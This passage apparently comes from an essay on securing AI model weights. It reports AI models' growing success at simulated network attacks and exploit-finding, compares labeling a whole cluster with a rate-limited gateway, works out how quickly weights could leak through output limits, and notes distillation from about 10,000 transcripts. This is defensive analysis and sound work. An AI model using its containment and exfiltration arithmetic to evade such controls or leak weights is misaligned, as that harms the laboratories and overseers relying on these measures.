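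Models have become better at finding flaws over the same period. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of a later OpenAI model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent on the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. In preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

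Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps only if they can install the repairs, which a site that has frozen its software to preserve a certificate cannot do. Freezing a large kernel and a GPU driver for a year was already risky when attackers had to search the code by hand, and is much harder to justify now. The risk is lower for a small program with a current proof, because it has fewer flaws to find and a repair takes less work to recheck.

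### Labeling the whole cluster or a small gateway

A laboratory that wanted to use labels could put them on every machine in the cluster or only on a gateway between the weights and everything else.

Labels on every machine would keep track of the many versions of the weights that training produces, such as intermediate checkpoints and smaller versions for cheaper hardware. The system would label each one automatically, because a process that had read Weights data could not write to a lower label. Someone who stole a researcher's password still could not open a forgotten checkpoint on a shared disk, whereas a gateway offers no protection between two programs on the same side of it.

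But everything else a training job writes would get the same label, including error messages and the charts researchers use to check whether training is working. Judging by ADEPT-50's overclassified files and the floating labels on compartmented mode workstations, somebody would have to downgrade this material all day. The job scheduler, the storage system and the backup program would all need exemptions. The labels would stop careless staff and ordinary malware, but the GPU driver would be in every machine's trusted computing base, so they probably wouldn't stop a state that had found a flaw in the driver.

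A gateway needs no GPU and can run a small kernel that does one job. Anthropic's Fermat experiment had a similar layout, though its purpose was to contain the agents. Each of the 1,000 agents worked in its own virtual machine without internet access, and all requests to the model, code repository and shared database went through one gateway. Most of the high-assurance systems of the 1980s and 1990s that found lasting customers were used as guards, in much the same position as this gateway.

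Military guards depended on a filter or a person to recognize secrets, and neither could reliably spot model weights hidden in ordinary answers. A gateway protecting weights can instead limit how much data leaves. At one megabit a second, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to leave. At four bytes per token, the same connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 agents that each receive 100 a second.

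An output limit works less well for a public service. Producing a trillion tokens a day takes about 370 megabits a second, and a thief who controlled all of that traffic could send out two terabytes in 12 hours. Storing the weights at lower precision would shorten the time further. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. A laboratory could divide a public service among many enclaves with separate limits, so that a thief would have to control many of them or wait much longer.

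The gateway is the better first investment, because a laboratory could build it with a small, formally verified kernel and patch it without stopping the cluster. Type enforcement on the cluster's machines could then protect stray checkpoints from ordinary programs, without the laboratory having to rely on those machines to stop a foreign state. Neither measure prevents distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack, and any gateway fast enough to be useful would let that much text through.
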